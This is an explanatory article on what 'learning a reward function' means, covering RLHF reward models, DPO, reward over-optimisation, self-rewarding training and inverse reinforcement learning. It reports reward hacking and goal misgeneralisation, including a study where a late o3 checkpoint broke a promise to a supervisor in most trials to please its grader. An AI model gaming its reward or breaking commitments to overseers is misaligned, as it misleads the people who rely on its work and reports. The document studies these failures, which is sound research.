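# Four meanings of "learning a reward function": reward models, inverse reinforcement learning, meta-learned intrinsic rewards and self-set goals

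## Rewards, trained agents and goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting. Each action changes the agent's surroundings and produces a number, called the reward, that grades the result. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more common. Engineers have used the method for board games and robots, and AI companies now use it to train the language models behind their chatbots.

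In the simplest case, a programmer writes the rule that assigns rewards. This is easy enough for a task like "finish the race", but for many tasks, such as "give helpful advice", nobody knows how to write the rule. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to have a machine learn it, and the phrase "an AI that learns its reward function" now covers at least four procedures. Arguments about advanced AI draw on all of them. A result about one procedure may not apply to another, and telling whether it does requires some vocabulary and a clear understanding of how a reward affects the agent that receives it.

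### States, actions and returns

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines it as a set of states S (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step t, the agent observes a state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and R maps the old state, the action and the new state to a number, rₜ.

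A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions: a state goes in, and probabilities for the available actions come out. In most current systems the policy is a neural network whose weights the training algorithm adjusts. The return from step t is the sum of all rewards from then on, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. Many methods also learn a value function, which predicts the return from a given state onward and can be wrong. The value function is easy to confuse with the reward, which is the score for the step just taken.

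Suppose a delivery robot is at a garden gate with a parcel for the front door. It can cross the lawn in 5 steps or follow the path in 9, and its reward function gives −1 per step and nothing else. With γ = 1, the return is −5 for the lawn and −9 for the path. With γ = 0.9, the returns are about −4.10 and −6.13. The lawn has the higher return in both cases. The household would much prefer the robot to stay off the grass, but the reward function doesn't include a penalty for crossing it.

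An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. If the robot recharges so that it can deliver parcels, recharging is an instrumental goal. Neither term appears in the mathematics above. The reward function assigns numbers to steps, and the trained robot's goals are a separate fact about the robot.

### Three jobs for one formula

The robot's formula, minus one per step, can train a policy. The robot tries both routes many times, and the training algorithm computes the returns and adjusts the weights until the robot crosses the lawn nearly every time. The engineers can then delete the formula, and the robot will still cross the lawn because the trained weights determine its route.

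The same formula can also score plans while the robot acts. A robot with a map of the garden can simulate each route, add up the rewards and take the route with the higher total. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, covers this as a separate topic called decision-time planning. If somebody adds a penalty of 10 for stepping on the lawn, the planner compares −15 for the lawn with −9 for the path and takes the path on its next trip. A robot that runs only on a trained policy keeps crossing the grass until someone retrains it.

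The formula may instead only describe the robot's behaviour from outside and play no part in producing it. A neighbour who has never seen the software might watch a different robot take the path every day and say it behaves as if crossing the lawn were penalised more than walking four extra steps. This inferred utility function may summarise the robot's choices perfectly even if the robot contains no such penalty. Its maker may simply have programmed it to follow paving stones.

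### Four procedures with one name

Four questions help clarify any "learned reward function": what data its makers fit it to, who sets the standard they judge it by, which of the three jobs it does (training, scoring plans or describing), and whether the trained agent pursues it.

A *reward model* is a network trained to predict which outputs judges prefer. The judges, who may be people or another AI, look at pairs of outputs and pick the better one. For example, the robot's household might watch recordings of two trips and choose between them. The judges and whoever instructs them set the standard. Engineers then usually use the network to train a policy, but even accurate predictions of the judges' choices don't determine what the policy ends up pursuing.

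*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour, without anyone rating that behaviour. For example, an algorithm takes recordings of a human courier who always uses the path and looks for a reward function that would explain this. The function is judged by how well it fits what the courier does. More than one function fits, since he could care about the lawn or about his shoes. At this stage the function only describes the courier's behaviour, but engineers can then use it for training or planning. A robot trained with it may or may not share the courier's motive.

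An *intrinsic reward* is one computed inside the agent, in addition to the task's reward or in place of it. When it is *meta-learned*, an outer loop tunes it. The loop trains a robot from scratch on one version of the intrinsic reward and measures the result by an outer objective, a separate standard that the designer fixes, such as parcels delivered per day. It then changes the reward's parameters and starts over, so the data are the outcomes of whole training runs. The reward function is used to train robots, and it can do this well even if no robot ever comes to pursue it.

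With *self-set goals*, the agent generates or selects its own targets (reach the hedge, get behind the shed) and rewards itself for reaching them. Researchers call such an agent autotelic. It bases these targets on what it has encountered so far, but its designers may still have written the rule for choosing targets or the test for having reached one, so the standard may not be entirely the agent's own. The reward trains a policy that usually takes the current target as an input, so researchers can check fairly easily whether the agent pursues a target by setting one and watching where the agent goes.

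### What training leaves in the agent

An agent pursues an outcome if its behaviour keeps steering towards that outcome when circumstances change. A description of the training set-up cannot establish whether an agent does this, because training covers only the circumstances it contains. For example, if every practice garden has a lamp over the front door, a robot that minimises steps and a robot that heads straight for the lamp earn the same returns, so the algorithm has no basis for favouring either. Telling them apart requires a test with the lamp somewhere else.

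In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", Alex Turner built on this to argue that training would not, in general, produce agents that care primarily about reward. He was considering policy-gradient methods without a planning model, which adjust the policy directly from experience. He used "reward optimiser" to mean an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward.

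His argument rests on what reward does mechanically. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot drops rubbish in a bin, and each press triggers an update. The update strengthens whatever computation led to the good outcome, such as spotting rubbish, gripping it and finding the bin. None of that computation concerned the button. Later the robot becomes clever enough to work out what the button does, and it considers pressing it. It judges that plan using the dispositions it already has, which are about rubbish. Judged that way, pressing the button gains nothing and might even turn the robot into one that leaves rubbish on the floor, so the robot has a reason not to press it.

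Turner took up two objections. Theorems show that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest return, but the proofs assume that the agent tries everything, and a real robot that tried everything would wreck itself first. The other objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore yield reward-seekers. Turner answered that it selects just as hard for anything that always comes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the maze, selection for reward is selection for reaching red objects. (He also pointed to evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who mostly want other things.)

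Turner's answer on selection works as a rebuttal, but it doesn't fully support his conclusion. It makes reward and the things that accompany it equally likely targets, and gives no reason to think reward is the less likely one. That reason has to come from the story about the button, in which thoughts of rubbish come first and thoughts of reward come late. The conclusion is also limited in scope, because a planner that scores each option with a reward function does choose by that function for as long as the function is in place. Turner accepted that an agent built explicitly to maximise reward would do so, and thought the share of an agent's computation that goes into search at run time was probably the key factor.

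### The coin at the end of the level

The classic experimental evidence for the gap comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used CoinRun, a platform video game that generates its levels automatically. The agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it with the coin in random reachable places.

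The agent ran and jumped as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and finished at the right-hand end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for in training. The reward function contained no mistake, but going right had always led to the coin in training, so pursuing either goal earned the same reward.

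Counting coins is a poor measure of the effect, because an agent running right will bump into many of them anyway. In a rerun for the paper *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely fixes the problem in this game. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Both methods require knowing which two things to separate in training.

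Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's policy and value function, which were trained together. They compared the value function's output on 950 images, with and without a coin in view. The output was high near the end wall, and the coin made no discernible difference. So they made the wall permeable. An agent that followed its value function would have stopped there, but in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, but its value function tracked the wall and its policy moved right regardless. We cannot tell what a trained agent pursues from its reward function, and in this case the value function would not have shown it either.

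In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests gave a reward. During training, chests outnumbered keys two to one, so collecting every key was useful. In the test, the researchers reversed the ratio, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory display. The agent now pursued keys for their own sake, although in training they had been useful only for opening chests.

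Strictly, "go right" is a reward function used to describe the agent's behaviour, and it may not be a goal the agent has. Langosco and colleagues called it the behavioural objective, meaning something the agent *appears* to optimise. To test whether a goal explains behaviour better than a mechanical rule does, they compared two explanations of a path through a grid: an agent was seeking some goal square, or a rule was mapping each observation to a move. The goal-seeking explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a path that headed reliably to the wrong square, and 0.0674 for one that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. They computed these figures for constructed paths in a small grid, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

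CoinRun fits Turner's account, since the agent learned to pursue something correlated with reward. But it cannot test the harder part of his claim, because the network saw only pixels and had no memory between frames. It could hardly have formed a concept of reward, let alone adopted or rejected it as a goal.

### Agents that know about the grader

A language model, by contrast, has already been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, tests and graders (the processes that score its answers) when reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early in training, and if they help the model earn reward, the algorithm will strengthen them. In 2025 Turner withdrew his argument that such thoughts would arrive too late. He said he now considered reward optimisation more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicted that ordinary training would not produce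 it spontaneously.

The main reply is that training might favour reward over rival goals. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that "get a high score" is a simple goal that applies in every training task, whereas "find the coin" helps in only one, so training may reinforce the first more often. Reward-seeking also takes less reasoning than planning to score well now for the sake of a distant aim. The extra reasoning about that aim would not help during training and might fade. The essay calls the outcome far from certain. It also notes that "seeking reward" is ambiguous, because an agent might seek the total for the whole episode or only the return Gₜ that follows its present action. With a single undiscounted reward at the end of the episode, the two are equal, so behaviour in training doesn't reveal which one the agent seeks.

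*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides some evidence on whether a model serves its users or its grader. The two are hard to distinguish because the model acts the same way in either case whenever users and grader agree. To make them disagree, the researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another; in the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. No document describes how an AI behaves, so the copies have no behavior to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured whose preference the code followed.

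OpenAI's model o3 was tested at four points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the model sided with the grader more late in the run than early. Its choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and company leadership.

A further test replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could finish its task only by using that tool. A late version of the model broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards task completion and company leadership that wants honesty. It did so 9 per cent of the time when those preferences were swapped. An early version broke the promise 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. The late version already broke its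 promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before reading any documents, so its behaviour changed mainly in response to reading that the grader rewards honesty.

This evidence goes well beyond CoinRun, because the late model's beliefs about its grader strongly affected what it did, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. It still falls short of Turner's test, because a model that breaks its promise does finish the task, and the model was never offered reward without doing the work. The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly short programming problems, and Højmark and colleagues concede that training on the documents may have changed the models in ways they did not check.

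Their measure also does not separate final from instrumental goals. A model whose final goal is the grader's approval and a model that seeks approval only to avoid being modified will both do what they believe the grader rewards. The two would behave differently once graders could no longer affect anything the second model cared about, because it would then have no reason to keep seeking approval.

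## A reward model fitted to human comparisons

Anyone can see whether a robot has done a backflip, but it is hard to write a function of joint positions and speeds that rewards only backflips. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to do backflips by comparing short video clips of its attempts. They made 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for them to grade directly, so they fitted a reward model to the comparisons and used its output as the reward.

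### From clips to a reward function

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in the simulated world, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model currently predicts. In the second, the software picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from recordings of the policy, and a person marks one clip as better, calls them equally good, or says they can't be compared. The software drops pairs that the person can't compare. In the third, the software refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

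People supply choices and the policy needs numbers, so the method requires a formula that connects the two. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards of two clips, each summed over the length of the clip. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

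Similarly, the difference between two players' chess ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made.

Suppose the delivery robot's household compares recordings of trips along the path with trips across the lawn, and prefers the path 80 per cent of the time. Under the formula, the odds of 0.8 to 0.2 equal exp(R₁ − R₂), where R₁ is the reward for the path. The fitted difference is ln 4, or about 1.39, in favour of the path, whereas the hand-written rule of minus one per step favoured the lawn by 4. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Those random answers add 5 percentage points to each side's share. The remaining answers split 75 to 15, so the difference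 becomes ln 5, or about 1.61.

Only the difference between the two rewards affects the predicted choices. Rewards of 1.39 and 0 predict the same choices as 101.39 and 100, so the researchers rescaled the numbers before using them. You also can't tell from the fit where the 80 per cent came from, because one person who wavers and a family of five in which one member doesn't care about the grass would both produce a difference of 1.39.

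### What the comparisons could teach

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent. In most cases the judges were contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to train agents that performed almost as well as agents trained directly on the score.

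The results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. The agent learned a good deal in most games but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a comparable agent trained on the real score. Random exploration rarely gets a car past its rivals, and the human judges tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. The curves for human feedback come from one training run per task, so small differences mean little. The researchers estimated that each game cost about 36 dollars in labour, at the US minimum wage, and about 25 dollars in computing.

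When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played the same rally over and over. Collecting new comparisons of the agent's current behaviour throughout training lets people mark down such behaviour as it appears.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) made this into a general research plan. The reward model learns the goal, and the policy learns to achieve it. The plan assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce one. Where people can't judge unaided, agents trained the same way on easier tasks would help them. A user judging a machine-written fantasy novel, for instance, could have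 other agents summarise the plot and check the prose. The paper leaves open whether the mistakes of one generation of helpers would grow in the next.

### Language models and the penalty for drifting

For a language model, the policy is the model itself: a prompt goes in and a reply comes out. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and asked people to pick the best of four pieces of text. They fitted a reward model r to the choices and trained the policy π on a modified reward,

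R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the reply, ρ the starting model and β a number that sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a reply 100 times as likely as it was under the starting model, that reply loses 4.6β. Averaged over the policy's replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also keeps the text coherent, which in the style tasks the judges had not been asked to grade.

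Judges preferred the continuations of a model tuned with 5,000 comparisons to those of the original model 86 per cent of the time. On summarising, the models trained with 60,000 comparisons became what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble. Judges liked these summaries better than ones written by people, but not better than the article's first three sentences. The judges were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some apparently used copying as a quick way to tell that a summary was accurate. On one of the summarising tasks, the researchers and the hired judges picked the same best option only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers warned that pleasing the judges does not show that the judgements capture what anyone cares about.

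In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI introduced InstructGPT and applied the method, by then called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to a much wider range of requests. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the language model learned to imitate. They then ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. A separate network with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) learned to predict these rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to write replies that this network scored highly, again with a drift penalty.

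Any two of the contractors agreed about 73 per cent of the time. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what the customers wanted. They also followed OpenAI's instructions, which prioritised helpfulness in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model was therefore fitted to the choices of 40 people under one company's guidelines, which is too narrow a basis for calling it a model of "human values".

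### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the middle step can be skipped. For any reward function r and penalty strength β, mathematicians can write down the policy that does best:

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

In words, the best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies up the replies with high reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible reply, which is hopeless in practice. Solving the equation for the reward gives

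r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. The formula then predicts people's choices from the policy and the starting model alone. Training can adjust the policy directly to make these predictions fit the comparisons, without fitting a reward model first or using reinforcement learning.

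Suppose the garden robot starts out equally likely to take either route. The household preferred the path in 80 per cent of comparisons, which gives a reward difference of ln 4. With β = 1, the best policy takes the path four times as often as the lawn, matching the household's split. With β = 0.5, the penalty is weaker and the odds rise to 16 to 1.

Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation (DPO) on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They reported that it controlled the sentiment of text better than the standard method and did at least as well as that method on summaries and short dialogues.

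The paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model", which is algebraically correct. The expression β log(π/ρ) describes how the policy differs from its starting point, but it can be computed for many pairs of language models, whatever they were trained on. It is an inferred utility function in the sense used earlier, and its existence is not evidence that the trained model contains a reward or tries to increase one.

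### Rubrics, AI judges and answers that can be checked

Rafailov and colleagues already described work in which a language model acts as the judge, labelling the preference data, and people contribute only a rubric, a written set of criteria for the judge to apply. For the delivery robot, a rubric might give points for staying off the grass and for closing the gate. Whoever writes the rubric sets the standard, but the AI judge decides what counts as "off the grass" in close cases. Some newer judges, called generative reward models, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

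Developers often don't need a learned reward model for mathematics and programming, because they can write a reward function that checks each output with a program, a proof checker or a list of correct answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes this as the most reliable form of reinforcement learning for language models. A language model trained with reinforcement learning in 2026 may therefore have had no learned reward function for much of its training.

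### When the score rises and the quality falls

A reward model only approximates its judges' preferences, and a policy trained on it will learn to exploit its errors. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment on three Atari games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The predicted score climbed throughout while the real score collapsed, a failure known as over-optimisation.

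Measuring it in language models would require an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided that expense by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They then fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels. Finally, they optimised replies against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

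They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, with no further training. The other way was reinforcement learning. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

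with a and b fitted to each proxy. The number a sets how fast quality improves early on, and b how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back. Both curves rise, peak and fall. By these formulas, best-of-n sampling peaks at d = a/2b and has lost its entire gain at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The proxy's own score gives no warning, since it goes on rising.

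Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of b. More comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. The drift penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so stopping early would have done as well. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

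Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to replies unlike any that the proxy was fitted to. Suppose longer answers were always better among the training examples. The proxy learns that length is good, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus well-behaved noise, optimising it would waste some effort on the noise, but quality would still go up.

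The experiment's main limitation is that a gold model supplies the labels. Its curves show how far a proxy departs from those labels, so they would not reveal a failure like the copied summaries, where the labels themselves departed from what people want.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, and it described them well. The gold score in that paper was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's replies to human-written ones, so a single AI judge was used in place of human judges. Correcting for length did not stop the gold score from declining and may have made the decline worse.

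Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their simplest case, with M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the gain over the starting model is at most about

σ √( 2 · min(K, log M) )

where σ is the spread in quality among possible replies. The logarithm arises because comparisons can at best identify the best reply among those compared, and the best of m random draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by only about σ√(2 log m). Once K exceeds log M, drifting further gains nothing. With 300,000 comparisons that point comes at about 12.6, and doubling the comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 3 per cent. The theory treats the quality of each reply as independent of every other, which is unrealistic, since a real reward model learns about similar replies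 together. But the square-root-logarithmic form matched experiments well, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies, and the policy apologised persistently until training broke down. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward rose during training. The model went from right to wrong on 141 of 320 test questions and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers also grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon.

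According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), refitting the reward model to new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. The survey also reports that judges which reason before answering beat simpler ones on test comparisons, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy is trained against them. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of replies is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be during training.

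### Models that grade their own answers

The model being trained can also be the judge, a setup researchers call self-rewarding. In 2025, several groups tried versions in which the reward is a statistic of the model's ordinary answers instead of a written verdict.

One such statistic is a majority vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model writes several solutions to a problem. The software finds the most common final answer and gives a reward of 1 to each solution that ends in it and 0 to the rest. The method should help as long as the majority is right more often than a single attempt. Another statistic is confidence. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) scores a solution by the average probability the model assigned to the words of its final answer, and reports that this outperformed other reward methods. A related measure, self-certainty, covers the whole solution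 and is high when the model gives particular next words much higher probability than the alternatives.

Training on majority votes can improve a model even though it provides no new information about which answers are right. On a single problem, it only reinforces the most common answer. If a model answers 12 in 60 per cent of its attempts and 15 in the other 40, voting rewards 12. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the favoured answer then goes to 1, whether or not it is correct. But training adjusts one set of weights on many problems at once. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* argues that the errors from bad votes partly cancel across a batch, while the useful adjustments add up. In its experiments on problems outside the training set where the majority had been wrong, the majority became right about three times as often as repeated sampling alone would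 explain. Training on verified answers still gave better results, and voting mostly improved the model's single attempts.

The gains tend not to last. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared majority voting and self-certainty as rewards across several models. Only a small model specialised in mathematics stayed stable over long training, and only under majority voting. Under self-certainty, it also collapsed after about 200 steps.

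Collapse takes a different form for each reward. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that when models are trained on self-certainty alone, their outputs shrink to near-identical templates of about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). It proposes combining self-certainty with voting. Under majority voting, a model can learn to give the same wrong final answer whatever its working, so that all its attempts agree and earn full reward. In a small experiment in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a model answered each of 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and training mostly drove it to the same letter on all of them.

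*Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models before and after such collapses. All of them got much worse at mathematics, which they had trained on. The models trained on confidence also got worse at programming and general knowledge, while the one trained on voting did about as well in those areas as before. It had apparently learned a trick with the answer box and otherwise kept its abilities.

Researchers wrote the rule that rewards agreement, chose how many attempts to compare and decided which problems to use. The model supplies the votes, so the answer that earns the reward changes as the model changes. But the model could not choose a different rule, and it would need some control over the rule to be writing its own reward function. The experiments also show that when training rewards agreement and no outside standard corrects the votes, the model can often agree with itself most easily if it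 stops answering the question.

### Whether the policy shares the judges' values

Leike and colleagues say one advantage of reward modelling is that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for, and hence whether its intentions match the user's. This follows only if the policy has come to pursue what the reward model scores. Later in the paper, they explain how this condition can fail. They define a "reward-result gap" between the reward model and the reward function that would best explain the trained agent's behaviour, and they accept that an agent can be misaligned even if its reward model is correct. The CoinRun agent is an example, since it ran to the wall despite having a faultless reward function.

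The word "value" adds to the confusion. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert points out that it means a forecast of future reward in reinforcement learning and a moral principle in discussions of alignment, and that researchers don't always specify which they mean in their papers. He also notes that practitioners mostly judge RLHF by performance on particular skills, and seldom by how closely the result matches specific values. A high score on such tests is good evidence that the reward model predicted the judges well enough to be useful in training, but little evidence of what the policy would do when what the judges approve of differs from what they actually care about.

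The smart copiers show that behaviour in training reveals little about what a policy is aiming for. A policy that aimed for accuracy, one that aimed for the judges' approval and one that copied out of habit would all have produced much the same summaries. An article with false opening sentences would distinguish the first policy from the other two. To distinguish those two, the researchers could tell the policy that its judges now dislike copying. Højmark and colleagues ran a test of this kind on o3. But o3's training run targeted capabilities, so we can't assume that a policy trained on human comparisons would show the same growing tendency to side with the grader.

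## A reward function inferred from behaviour

For many tasks, nobody has compared clips, but there are plenty of recordings of people doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses these recordings to look for a reward function that would explain what the people did. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) suggested using IRL to teach a machine a skill from an expert's example and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

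Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a reward function used only to imitate an expert can misdescribe the expert's motives, provided it leads to the right behaviour. If the aim is instead to learn what a person wants, the reward function must be accurate.

### One courier, many rewards

Ng and Russell began with behaviour that is assumed to be optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition that a reward function must then meet. When the reward depends only on the state, the condition is

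Σ P(s′|s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) for every state s and every other action a

Here a* is the action the person took, P gives the probability of each next state, and V(s′) is the return from s′ onward under the candidate reward function if the person keeps acting as observed. The formula means that no other action would have led to a higher return from the next state onward, on average.

The human courier always takes the 9-step path and never the 5-step route across the lawn. If each step has a reward of −1 and crossing the lawn carries an extra penalty of p, the path scores −9 and the lawn −5 − p, so the path is best whenever p is above 4. Penalties of 4.1 and 4,000 therefore both fit his behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because every route then scores 0 and the path is as good as any other.

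Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue. They addressed it by preferring reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but for the courier it favours the largest penalty the software allows, because a bigger penalty always widens the margin.

### Taxi drivers and maximum entropy

People also fail to be optimal. If the courier crosses the lawn one day in five, no penalty except exactly 4 makes both of his habits optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by letting the reward set the probability of each route:

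P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z

Here ζ is a route, f(ζ) counts its features (miles of motorway, number of left turns), θ gives the reward for each feature, and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all routes, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Many probability distributions would reproduce the average feature counts in the recordings. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy (the most evenly spread) because it adds no preferences beyond those the counts require. This choice produces the exponential form. With only two routes, the expression reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula used for comparing clips.

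If the courier takes the path 80 per cent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. Setting exp(p − 4) equal to 4 gives p = 4 + ln 4, or about 5.39. If he takes the path 99 per cent of the time, p is about 8.6. If he never crosses the lawn, the estimate of p grows without limit.

To fit the weights, the software first guesses them and computes how often each feature would appear. It then raises the weight of any feature that the real drivers used more than predicted and lowers the others, until the predicted counts match the real ones. Ziebart and colleagues applied this to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cars they tracked for 12 weeks and over 100,000 miles. The road map had more than 300,000 segments, but the reward function had 22 features, covering road type, speed, lanes and turns.

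They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72 per cent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. It matched at least nine-tenths of the distance on 53 per cent of trips, compared with 43 per cent for the fastest-route model. So the drivers at least drove as if they cared about something besides time.

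The 2008 method handles chance events only approximately. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, lets each action depend only on what the agent has seen so far. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular formulation at that time.

### What more watching can settle

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which route is best. Neither does giving the courier 3 points for reaching the birdbath and taking 3 away when he leaves it, because the total for every completed trip stays the same. Watching him therefore can't reveal whether those points exist, but for these trips it doesn't matter.

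We can reduce other ambiguity by watching the courier in more gardens. The estimate of 5.39 assumed a step cost of exactly 1. If the step cost is c, we can infer from the 80 per cent figure only that p − 4c is about 1.39, which fits a large penalty with a high step cost as well as a small penalty with a low one. Suppose that in a second garden, where the path is only 2 steps longer than the lawn, he takes the path 96.7 per cent of the time. Then p − 2c is about 3.39. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives a c of 1 and a p of 5.39.

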